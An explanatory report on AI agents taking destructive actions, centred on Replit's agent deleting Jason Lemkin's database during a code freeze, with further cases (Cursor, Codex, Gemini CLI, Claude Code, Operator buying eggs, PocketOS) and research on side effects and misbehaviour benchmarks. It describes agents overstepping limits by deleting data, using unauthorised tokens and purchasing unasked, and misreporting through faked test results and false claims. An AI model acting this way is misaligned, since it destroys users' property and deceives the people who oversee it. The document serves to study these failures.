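# Destructive and irreversible actions by AI agents, and the Replit database deletion

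## How Replit's agent deleted a database and what it said afterwards

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a database connection or a web browser, over many steps. People use agents to write software, sort files, send messages and buy things. Because an agent carries out steps that a chatbot would only suggest, its mistakes can do damage before anyone has looked at them. Since 2025, users have reported agents deleting files, wiping databases and taking other drastic steps nobody had asked for.

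The best-known case involves Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025, Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want in plain language, a practice called "vibe coding". Replit's agent deleted the app's database even though Lemkin had forbidden all changes. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered.

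A production database holds an application's live data, the records its users see. Developers usually build and test against a separate development database, where a mistake does little harm. Lemkin's app used one database for both. He had not realised this, and in a later SaaStr article about the incident he called it the biggest issue of all. A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change a program or its data. Many companies enforce a freeze with software that rejects changes, but on Replit Lemkin could only type the instruction and hope the agent would follow it. A checkpoint is a saved state of a project, and a rollback returns the project to that state.

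### The order of events

Lemkin described his first days on Replit in a SaaStr blog post, *Vibe Coding Is the Future But Roll Your Own?*, which The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) dates to 12 July. He made a rough prototype within hours and enjoyed it enormously. He then began a second project that he hoped people would pay for, and after about three days and $200 he thought it was perhaps a tenth finished. By day 7 he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

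By then Lemkin was also complaining about the agent. In 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025), a podcast episode of 17 July, he said it had overwritten his code all weekend without asking. He said it was lying to him and that "it finally admitted it lied on purpose". That quotation comes from SaaStr's undated recap of the episode, which also mentions a deleted database. Either SaaStr wrote the recap after the next day's deletion, or the agent had deleted a database before.

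On 17 July, day 8 of the experiment, Lemkin wrote that the agent had been deceptive all day and "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". He thought the worst part was that it had misreported the result of a unit test, a small automatic check that one piece of a program works. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* recounts that he had the agent write an apology email and found half-truths in that too. He still ended the day fairly positive about the tool, which he liked for its writing and for trying out ideas.

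Lemkin disclosed the deletion on X on 18 July. He had told the agent to freeze the code, and when he came back to the project the records were gone. The agent said they covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, and Lemkin later repeated those figures. He was building the app for SaaStr's community and regarded the data as live. The Stack doubted that "production" was the right word for the database of a quickly made pet project, and the objection has some merit, since the app was days old.

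When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, so the deletion was reversible. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized*, reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish-language blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with restoring it.

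Reporters also disagree about dates, usually by one day. The Register dates the complaint about fake data to 18 July and the post about the rollback to 19 July. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces the rollback post with the date 18 July, and Tom's Hardware puts the complaint on day 8 and the deletion on day 9. Time zones would explain most of this. Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, puts the deletion on day 8, which nobody has reconciled with the other accounts. All three news reports place the invented data before the deletion.

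On 20 July Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote publicly that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", which he called "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit was separating development and production databases, among other changes. According to NDTV, he also promised to refund Lemkin and conduct a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

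The agent broke a code freeze again that same day, according to The Register's dates. It made another change seconds after Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. He reported no lost data this time. The agent had already written long, abject apologies for ignoring the same instruction, but they had no visible effect on what it did next. Lemkin also found that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database. He concluded that the service was not ready for the non-programmers it was trying to attract.

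Tom's Hardware reported that he would not trust Replit with further projects, but he had gone back to the tool within a day of the deletion. SaaStr's *Vibe Coding* describes him presenting at Replit some months later on the ten or more apps he had built this way.

### The command, the reason and the missing logs

The screenshots Lemkin posted include the agent's own account of what it had done. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent identified the command as `npm run db:push`. The `npm run` part starts a script that the project defines, and a script named `db:push` conventionally makes a database match the table layout in the project's code. Where the two differ, such a script can drop a table and recreate it, deleting every row in the old table. This fits the version in CPG, where the agent explained that it had dropped the production tables and left empty ones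 in their place.

The agent said it deleted the database because it saw empty query results, meaning that the database had returned no records, and "panicked instead of thinking". It also listed the instructions it had broken, including a rule in replit.md, the file that holds a Replit project's standing instructions for the agent, and an order to make no more changes without explicit permission.

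Most retellings overlook that the empty results came before the agent ran `db:push`. If the queries were working properly, an earlier step had already deleted the data, and the agent confessed to the wrong act. If the queries were failing for some other reason, such as a wrong connection, the records were still there and the command destroyed them. Masad's statement establishes that the agent deleted the data, but not which step did so.

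A log of the session would settle the question, but The Stack noted at the time that Lemkin had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. A postmortem from Replit would have been the natural place to publish the missing details. Masad gave his account to Fast Company, but it is unclear whether Replit ever published a postmortem. Lemkin's later article covers Replit's response in detail and doesn't cite one.

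Some parts of the story are much better supported than others. Replit confirmed the deletion and that an agent doing development work had reached production data, and it acknowledged the complaints about code freezes. The wording of the freeze, the number of warnings, the faked test results and the second breach come from Lemkin's posts, which he wrote within hours of the events and partly backed with screenshots. The details of the command, the empty queries, the panic and the number of lost records come from the agent's answers to an angry user.

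Those answers deserve the least weight, partly because of how Lemkin asked. He told the agent that it had "deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent agreed and based its list of failings on that sentence. He later asked it to rate the severity of its conduct on a scale of 100, and newspapers around the world printed the answer, 95. Nobody had defined the scale or given the agent anything to compare its conduct with, so a different question might well have produced a different number.

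### Two errors in the retelling

Lemkin complained of fake data the day before he disclosed the deletion, but many accounts say the agent deleted the database and then invented thousands of people to hide the loss. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) gives this order of events. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident register, does the same and adds that the data loss was permanent. The confusion probably began with Lemkin's phrase "covering up", which he used about bugs in the app.

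The figure of 4,000 fictional people comes from a LinkedIn video that The Register describes without giving its date. In it, Lemkin says he has just spent "a weekend of vibe hacking" and is worried about safety. He used nearly the same words in the podcast of 17 July, so the video was very likely made that week too, before the deletion. Even if it was made later, no screenshot or post links the invented people to an attempt to conceal the missing records. When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent admitted it immediately and at length.

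He does say that it was evasive at first. In a podcast a week later, he said that an agent will hide what it did and "use passive voice like it did with me". In CPG's account, the agent first told him that the system was empty and then confirmed that it had emptied it, which may be what he meant.

Sources also differ on what Lemkin had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS". In The Register's report, the remark comes directly after the mention of the fictional people, which suggests he was telling it not to invent data. Lemkin's own article for SaaStr lists eleven warnings about the code freeze. A newsletter, Leo's Lightbulbs' *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data*, describes them as eleven orders to leave the production system alone. Lemkin's article is a first-hand account, unlike the newsletter, but it is later than the video, which shows him speaking during the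 week itself. He may well have shouted at the agent about both invented data and the code freeze. The evidence does not support the popular version, in which the agent read eleven separate orders to spare the database and then deleted it.

### Whether the agent lied

Lemkin called the agent a liar from the first week, and headlines repeated the accusation. On the usual philosophical definition, a person lies by saying something they believe is false and intending the hearer to believe it. Someone who passes on a wrong train time in good faith has not lied. A confabulation is a false statement that a model produces because it sounds plausible, without evidence of intent to deceive. Doctors first used the term for patients who unknowingly fill gaps in their memory with invented events. The AI industry more often says "hallucination".

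Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions. One can avoid much of that dispute by checking the session log for whether the agent had already read something that contradicted its statement, and whether its false statements tended to be ones that would keep the user from finding out.

The invented test results come closest to a lie. If the agent ran the unit test, saw it fail and reported a pass, it had the correct result and its false report served to hide the failure. If it never ran the test, and wrote "all tests pass" because summaries of finished programming work generally contain such a line, the report was confabulation. Lemkin's posts do not show which of these happened. Gil describes a fake algorithm from the days before the deletion, and an admission by the agent that it had been "lazy and deceptive". A sham routine that makes a broken feature look as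 if it works would also suggest deception.

Programmers routinely fill an unfinished app with made-up people to check that its pages display properly, so invented records are weaker evidence of deceit than they seem. An agent that invents records against orders has disobeyed, but it has deceived only if it presents them as real. Lemkin says Replit's agent did something similar with its fake reports.

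The claim that rollback was impossible looks much more like confabulation. It was false and specific, including the detail that the agent had destroyed all versions of the database. Nothing in the published parts of the session would have shown the agent that rollback was possible. The claim also didn't improve the agent's standing with Lemkin, because it made the damage sound worse than it was, and someone trying to conceal a deletion would be unlikely to volunteer that it was total and permanent.

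Replit's explanation fits this statement well. A company spokesperson attributed the false statements to "hallucinations", according to Leo's Lightbulbs, and Analytics India Magazine lists mandatory access to internal documentation among Masad's remedies, which implies that the agent had been working without it. Lemkin accepted the point, and his article lists the missing documentation among the five causes of the trouble. But missing documentation cannot be the whole explanation, because Replit's public quick-start guide already stated that a rollback undoes "any database changes", as The Stack noted, and neither the agent nor Lemkin looked it up. Lemkin later told Nolan that he should have challenged the claim.

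The charge of deliberate lying rests on the agent's confession. Masad confirmed that its central admission was true, but the motives it gave are harder to trust. When a user asks a model why it did something, the model has no record of its motives to consult, so it composes an answer from the conversation and from patterns in its training text. Human writing contains many accounts of people who panicked and made a catastrophic error of judgement. Accusing a model and demanding reasons makes it more likely to produce a similar account, whether or not anything inside it resembled panic. At least one other claim in the confession is also hard to believe. The agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", but Lemkin had started the project about a week before.

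The same doubt applies with more force to the earlier admission that the agent had lied on purpose. Lemkin said the agent "finally" admitted this, which suggests that he had asked more than once. A week after that podcast, in 20VC's *How Do All Providers Deal with Anthropic Dependency Risk* (2025), he described what he had learned about Claude, the Anthropic model that powered Replit's agent. He thought its overriding aim was to please the user. He said that it tries on the first request, begins to cheat on the second, and on the third "goes off the rails and makes stuff up". If he is right, a confession obtained by repeated asking deserves very little trust.

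By then his own view had moved somewhat towards Replit's. He continued to say that Claude lies, but in SaaStr's recap of the second podcast he corrects himself and says that, more accurately, "it speaks truthfully about facts … it has made up". A speaker who believes the made-up facts it states is not lying. That describes the rollback claim well, but it doesn't settle whether the agent lied about the unit test, because the agent may have seen the real result.

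## Other incidents and the ways agents exceed what they were asked to do

Agents fail in several ways that have little in common, though headlines about cases like Lemkin's tend to use "went rogue" for all of them. An agent's mandate is what the user has asked for or allowed, including limits a reasonable person would assume. An agent can break an explicit instruction, as Replit's agent did when it changed a database during a code freeze. It can also do something the user never requested and never thought to forbid, such as buying an item it was only supposed to look up. And it can attempt a step the user allowed and get it wrong.

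The type of failure affects what would have helped. An agent that botches an allowed step is already trying to follow its instructions, so sterner instructions would change little. Incidents often involve more than one of these failures, and some are hard to classify.

### Breaking an explicit instruction

Apart from Replit's, the plainest example involves Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Crane, a software company founder who had just lost a database of his own, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. In December 2025, Crane writes, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the order and immediately ran more commands. During the incident, it deleted files and shut down running programs.

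A Cursor employee publicly blamed "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". Plan Mode should restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. The fault therefore lay partly in Cursor's software, which should have blocked the commands whatever the model produced. Crane, who was building a case against Cursor, tells the story second-hand and doesn't mention any recovery. He calls the deleted files "tracked", meaning a version control system kept earlier copies, so the user could probably restore most of them.

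A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, is harder to classify. The user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to delete unnecessary files in a project directory. Codex deleted about 700 GB of files from all over the C: drive, and the user noticed only when Windows began refusing access to protected files. The user had to repair the operating system and hoped to recover some of the remaining files with recovery software. Codex had permission to delete files, but only within the project directory. A mistake in a file path could explain why it went beyond that limit, and this seems more likely than a deliberate choice because wiping a system drive does nothing to tidy a project.

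### Botching an allowed step

Anuraag Gupta's loss of his files in July 2025 is the best-documented case of an agent mishandling a step it was allowed to take. Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was comparing Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code. The technology news site Slashdot quotes him calling himself a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding". *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, dates the loss to 21 July, three days after Lemkin disclosed his.

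Gupta wanted the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one called "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retraces what happened from Gupta's analysis. The agent correctly pointed out that it could not rename a folder while working inside it, and sensibly proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.

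The incident began when the agent ran `mkdir` to create a folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.

It then ran the Windows `move` command on the files. `move` puts a file inside the destination if that is an existing folder, but if nothing with that name exists, it gives the file that name. The first file therefore took the name meant for the folder, and each later file replaced the one before it until only the last was left.

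Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its work. The agent tried to retrieve the files from a folder that had never existed. It then wrote that it had "failed you completely and catastrophically" and called the loss irreversible. Replit's agent had wrongly said the same about its own deletion a few days earlier, but this claim was probably right because overwritten files do not go to the Recycle Bin. WinBuzzer also describes the loss as permanent.

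Gupta filed a bug report with Google and attached what the AI Incident Database calls a purported record of the full session. Outsiders can check his account against this record, which they can't do for Lemkin's. The agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", a more tentative explanation than the retellings suggest. It had to guess because it had never checked whether the folder existed. Gupta thought this missing check was the central error. Listing the contents of the parent folder after `mkdir` would have shown that the new folder was missing.

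A mistake about what was on the disk also caused a much larger loss in September 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The developer was working on software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent had successfully finished most of its repairs and was rebuilding a testing environment when the deletion occurred.

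The testing environment contained junctions, which are Windows links from one folder to another. A junction looks like an ordinary folder in most listings, but its files are stored elsewhere. Removing only the junction leaves those files intact, while a program that opens it and deletes everything inside destroys the originals. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes plus* attributes the deletion to a clean-up script that the agent had written. The script treated the junctions as real folders, followed them into the live project and emptied it.

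The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository. Git, the program most developers use to record every version of their files, keeps that record only in a hidden folder alongside the project unless someone copies it elsewhere. SC Media UK describes the file history as unrecoverable and mentions no recovery of the files. Reddit users criticised the developer for keeping no remote copy. The only evidence for the incident is the developer's own account. TechRadar relied on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted, and SC Media UK relied on TechRadar. But the mechanism is familiar, because human programmers have written clean-up scripts with the same flaw.

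In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, a more recent Anthropic model, wiped a live database by running a command meant mainly for comparing things. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the event to 28 July and attributes the report to a Reddit user, Alone_Ad_3375. This developer was reworking a personal website and had connected the agent directly to the site's production database, hosted on Supabase. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, whose title quotes the agent's admission: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Antipov says the developer allowed the agent to run commands and to fix problems with the site's content and database schema (the layout of its tables).

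The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database layouts, to run `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a layout. To compare them, Prisma may need to replay the project's migrations (the recorded history of changes to its tables) in a spare "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the production database and began to rebuild its tables from an outdated set of migrations.

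The reset affected all 22 tables. Nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared, along with the settings for 21 comparison pages and the site's users, reviews and likes. Two tables vanished completely because the old migrations did not include them. The agent then interrupted its normal progress reports, wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and told the developer what had happened. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to do unplanned work on the site.

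Antipov says the agent mistook the production database for a temporary one. The agent may instead have known which database the address belonged to and misunderstood what Prisma does with a shadow database. Either way, the developer had given it access to production and asked it to repair the schema, so the agent was allowed to take this step but did it badly.

In all three cases, the agent's commands would have been harmless if its assumptions had been correct. Gemini CLI was trying to move files, Claude Code was trying to clear out a test environment, and Opus 5 was trying to compare table layouts. An order to leave the user's data alone might not have stopped any of them, because none of these aims conflicted with it.

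### Going past a limit nobody stated

Other agents have competently done things their users did not want. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser for the user. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. As he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he also logged it in to his grocery delivery accounts without considering that they held his credit card details.

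Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to another delivery service, Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app notified him of a purchase.

Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19. A $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees. The eggs arrived, and Fowler mentions no refund.

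Fowler had never told Operator not to buy anything, but most people would understand that a request to find the cheapest eggs leaves the decision to buy with the person asking. Operator also broke a rule stated by OpenAI, which said it was supposed to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, explicitly including purchases. It also chose eggs that cost more than twice as much as the ones it had already found. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* carries a machine-made classification of the case as a "lack of capability or robustness", which describes the choice of eggs better than the missing confirmation.

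OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun introducing stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI already knew of other cases.

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a simple agent he had written that let Claude run commands on his laptop and read the results. He wanted to connect to his desktop computer but did not know its address on his home network. In a post that Neowin reproduces, he says he asked the agent to find the desktop and log in to it over SSH, a standard way of controlling one computer from another. He then walked away and forgot about it for ten minutes.

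The agent found the desktop and logged in, which completed the task, but it kept going. According to the rest of the post, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, it looked around the system and began upgrading software, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The upgrade was slow, so the agent investigated why. When the upgrade finished and the machine was still not using the new kernel, the agent edited the configuration of the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. After that, the computer would not boot.

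The agent needed no password, because Shlegeris's laptop held a digital key to the desktop, and his account there had full administrative rights. His request did not mention upgrades, so the agent exceeded it at first. It is less clear whether the later steps were unauthorized, because Shlegeris writes that at some point he was "amused enough to just let it continue", which arguably extended the agent's mandate. He does not make clear how much damage the agent did after he returned, and he does not report repairing the machine. He could probably have fixed it, since a faulty bootloader normally leaves the files on the disk intact.

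### The PocketOS deletion

Fowler and Shlegeris had each given an agent access for one purpose that could also be used for others, but in the PocketOS case the agent found the access itself. PocketOS, Crane's company, makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, customers and vehicles. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database on Friday 24 April 2026, going by the dates in Crane's post.

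The agent was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing changes. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To delete it, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets one program send commands to another. It found a token in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

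Crane and Railway agree on this and quote the same command. The agent's reasons are less certain because they come from an explanation that Crane requested afterwards. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its rules. Crane treats the statement about breaking rules as proof that the safeguards in Cursor and in his own project both failed.

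The rules it quoted do not fully support that. One forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, and `volumeDelete` is not a Git command. The other was an emphatic order never to guess. The agent did break that rule if its account is true, but such a broad order gives little guidance about any particular step. The strongest criticism of the agent is that nobody had asked it to delete anything or given it that token for this work. PocketOS is therefore mainly a case of an agent crossing unstated limits, although the agent also made a mistake in carrying out its own plan by choosing a volume that was in production use.

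Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have limited the token's access. Crane created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. He claims that every Railway token has unlimited power and that customers cannot restrict one to a particular environment. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists several narrower tokens, including one limited to a single project and environment. Crane's token had the broadest access available. If Abdelwahab's list is accurate, Crane was wrong about the options. But Abdelwahab supports Crane's main complaint by conceding that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

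Crane and Abdelwahab described the backups differently. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and he quoted a sentence to that effect from Railway's documentation. His newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab said that the command had made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, and that the company keeps separate off-site copies of all customers' data in case of disasters. Both accounts can be true if PocketOS lost its ordinary backups and Railway still had a disaster copy. Abdelwahab did not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

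More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. He restored the three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. On 27 April he announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab says PocketOS recovered all of it. Articles that rely only on Crane's first post therefore overstate the final loss, though the post accurately described what he knew at the time.

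Another Railway customer fared worse than PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, the customer asks for help with a volume lost on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the website. PocketOS got its data back after the same command deleted its volume. If Railway really kept off-site copies for everyone, the earlier customer's data may have been recoverable too.

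## Side effects, irreversibility and how often agents cause harm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described this kind of damage years before anyone gave a language model a command line. The paper called it a negative side effect, meaning harm that an agent causes to something unrelated to its task while pursuing that task.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces harmful side effects to the way designers state goals. If a designer rewards an agent for only one result, the agent has no reason to protect anything else. In the paper's example, a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could deduct points for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such mishap in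 advance. The designer actually wants the task done "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

A typed request leaves out the same things. People who ask an agent to fix a credential don't add that it should keep the customer database. Language models have an advantage over the robot because their training text makes it clear that people want to keep their databases, but the PocketOS deletion shows that this is not always enough. Some losses are failures at the task itself rather than side effects. Gemini CLI, for example, destroyed the files Gupta had asked it to move.

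Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising an agent for any "change to the environment". People have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so a random change will hurt more often than it helps. But change is hard to define. If the penalty grows with every difference from the starting state, the agent can reduce it by stopping other people from changing things too. On a live database, an agent could lower its penalty by blocking customers' new orders.

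### Reversibility as a measure of damage

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues measured damage by what the agent can no longer restore, so the designer does not need to know which objects matter. Any mistake counts as little damage if the agent can still restore the old state.

The crudest version checks only whether the agent can return to the state that would have existed without it. Once the agent has broken one vase it can't, so the penalty reaches its maximum and breaking ninety-nine more costs nothing extra. Krakovna and colleagues replaced this check with relative reachability, which covers every state the world could be in. For each state, they compare how easily the agent can reach it now with how easily it could have reached it had it done nothing. The penalty is the average loss:

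penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(idle, s) − R(now, s), 0)

Here N is the number of states, s stands for each state in turn, and R(x, s) is the reachability of s from x. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in that state and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise, each step the agent needs to get there multiplies it by 0.9 in this example. Taking the maximum with zero prevents states that have become easier to reach from cancelling out losses elsewhere.

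Suppose a database has only two states, records intact and records gone, and the agent can delete the records in one step.

| | Agent does nothing | Deletes, no backup | Deletes, one-step restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability of "records intact" | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reachability of "records gone" | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Without a backup, the reachability of the intact state drops from 1 to 0 and the other state gets no harder to reach, so the average loss is 0.5. With a one-step restore, the intact state's reachability drops to 0.9 and the average loss is 0.05. If the restore took ten steps, the average loss would be about 0.33.

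Whether a deletion is irreversible depends on the command and on whether usable copies of the data exist, so the same command can cause permanent loss in one system but not in another. Lemkin and PocketOS got their data back because such copies existed. An agent therefore cannot tell how dangerous a deletion is from the command alone. It has to find out what copies exist and whether anyone can access them.

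The comparison with an agent that "does nothing" also has to be defined carefully, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. An agent penalised for irreversible changes from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because nobody can restore the dish once the customer has eaten it. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would fall off the end of the belt and break. If the agent is penalised for differences from a world in which it never acted, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world.

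Krakovna and colleagues preferred to compare the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action, and they followed delayed effects forward in time. With this "stepwise" comparison, relative reachability avoided both faults and still distinguished one broken vase from a hundred. They tested it only on a simple learning agent in these toy worlds. The formula is more useful for thinking about agents than for controlling them, because a company's servers have far too many possible states to list.

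### Harm that a restore does not repair

Some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, and Krakovna and colleagues wanted their agent to take them. They multiply the penalty by a constant and subtract it from the reward for the task, so an irreversible action is justified only if the reward is large enough. An agent would then break the eggs but would not break a vase to save a few steps.

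But the constant only sets the size of the penalty, so if the reward is high enough, the agent will still break the vase, whether or not its owner agreed. The formula also gives every state equal weight, so it penalizes deleting a worthless temporary file as much as deleting a customer list if neither can be recovered. The Codex user wanted some files permanently deleted but not the rest of the drive, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

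Reversible actions can also be wrong. A shop might refund the eggs Operator bought, but the agent still spent someone else's money without asking. Lemkin reported no lost data when Replit's agent broke the code freeze a second time, but the agent had still overruled the person entitled to decide. People declare a freeze so that they can rely on nothing changing while they test or investigate, and restoring the code afterwards does not recover the time they lost.

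Nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read, but most emails do no harm. An agent that treated sending an email as seriously as deleting a database would be too cautious to be useful.

Reversibility and permission are therefore separate matters, and an agent has to get both right. But the harder a step is to undo, the worse it is to be wrong about what the user wanted, and the stronger the case for asking first.

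Amodei and colleagues also wanted agents to avoid situations in which they could easily do harm. For example, they preferred that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water there. The PocketOS agent took a similar risk when it picked up a token that could delete the company's data. An agent's power to do harm is hard to measure. One candidate measure, empowerment, is based on how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives an agent almost no power, because the agent can only press it or not press it.

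### Failures that users reported

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 problem reports from the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding projects, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these down to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. All 547 arose in ordinary work, without anyone trying to make the agent misbehave.

The reviewers labelled 134 of the failures, or 24.5%, as destructive operations, meaning an agent had permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation. In one, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that did not work. The most common label, applied to 221 failures, was for breaking a user's instructions or constraints. A failure could carry more than one label.

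Another 86 failures are labelled "Deception", which covers claims to have done or investigated something when there is no evidence that the agent did. Al Hasan and Biswas say the label describes the output and implies nothing about intent, so it includes confabulations. In one report, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code and leave existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. It then said it had reversed the change, but the change was still there. A further 53 failures involved forged evidence, such as invented terminal output. Lemkin's complaint about a false test result is of this kind.

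The study is good evidence that Lemkin's experience was not a freak event, but its figures can't be used to calculate how often agents cause harm. People rarely report sessions that go well, so nobody knows how many sessions to divide the 134 destructive operations by. Users are also more likely to report a deleted project than a badly worded comment, which probably inflates the share of serious cases. Al Hasan and Biswas put that share at 326 of the 547.

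Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge these limits, but they write that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy". They point out that over 65% of the failures arose while agents were fixing bugs or setting up software, but this may be because developers give agents those jobs most often. The better evidence is that failures in these jobs were also more severe than failures in writing documentation, though the study covers only failures that somebody chose to report.

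The number of labels roughly doubled between June and July 2025, the month Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, and rose again in August. Agents may have become more destructive that summer, or more people may have been using them.

### Tests with a known number of attempts

Benchmarks can measure how often agents cause harm, because researchers set the tasks and count every run. In 2023 Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, an early benchmark that used a language model to imitate the tools so that no real files were at risk. Newer benchmarks let agents change actual files in isolated copies.

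In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assembled about 7,400 tasks from 115 real code projects, such as completing a function, moving it to another file, deleting a file or running a test. They checked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including deletions nobody had requested. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three open-source agents (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno) with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Coder-30B. The models all date from 2025, so the results describe an older generation.

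Agents made unrequested deletions in at most 0.5% of runs when the task was to write code, but in 3.5% to 24% of runs when it was to move or delete files. Claude Code's rate on the file tasks was 12%. Some of these deletions were mistakes made while attempting an allowed step. In one task, agents were asked to find and remove a file that did not belong in its folder, and they removed the wrong file because they had not checked how the files depended on each other. The rate also varied with the software around the model. GPT-5 made unrequested deletions in 24% of file-management runs with smolagents and in 12% with Agno.

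Do and colleagues also built CODE-KIT, a system to reduce misbehaviour. It uses a second model to pick a few relevant rules and specialised tools for each task. A tool for editing one function, for example, cannot alter the rest of the file. They report that CODE-KIT cut misbehaviour by up to 52%. This was for smolagents with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the average across all 11 measures fell from 12.77% to 6.11%.

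Unrequested deletions fell much less, from 3.33% to 2.50%. Over two fifths of the total improvement came from a measure of whether the agent had read the right files, which is good practice, though failing to do it isn't harm in itself. Written rules without the new tools did worse. With smolagents, they slightly raised the average and increased unrequested deletions to 5%, but with OpenHands they reduced both.

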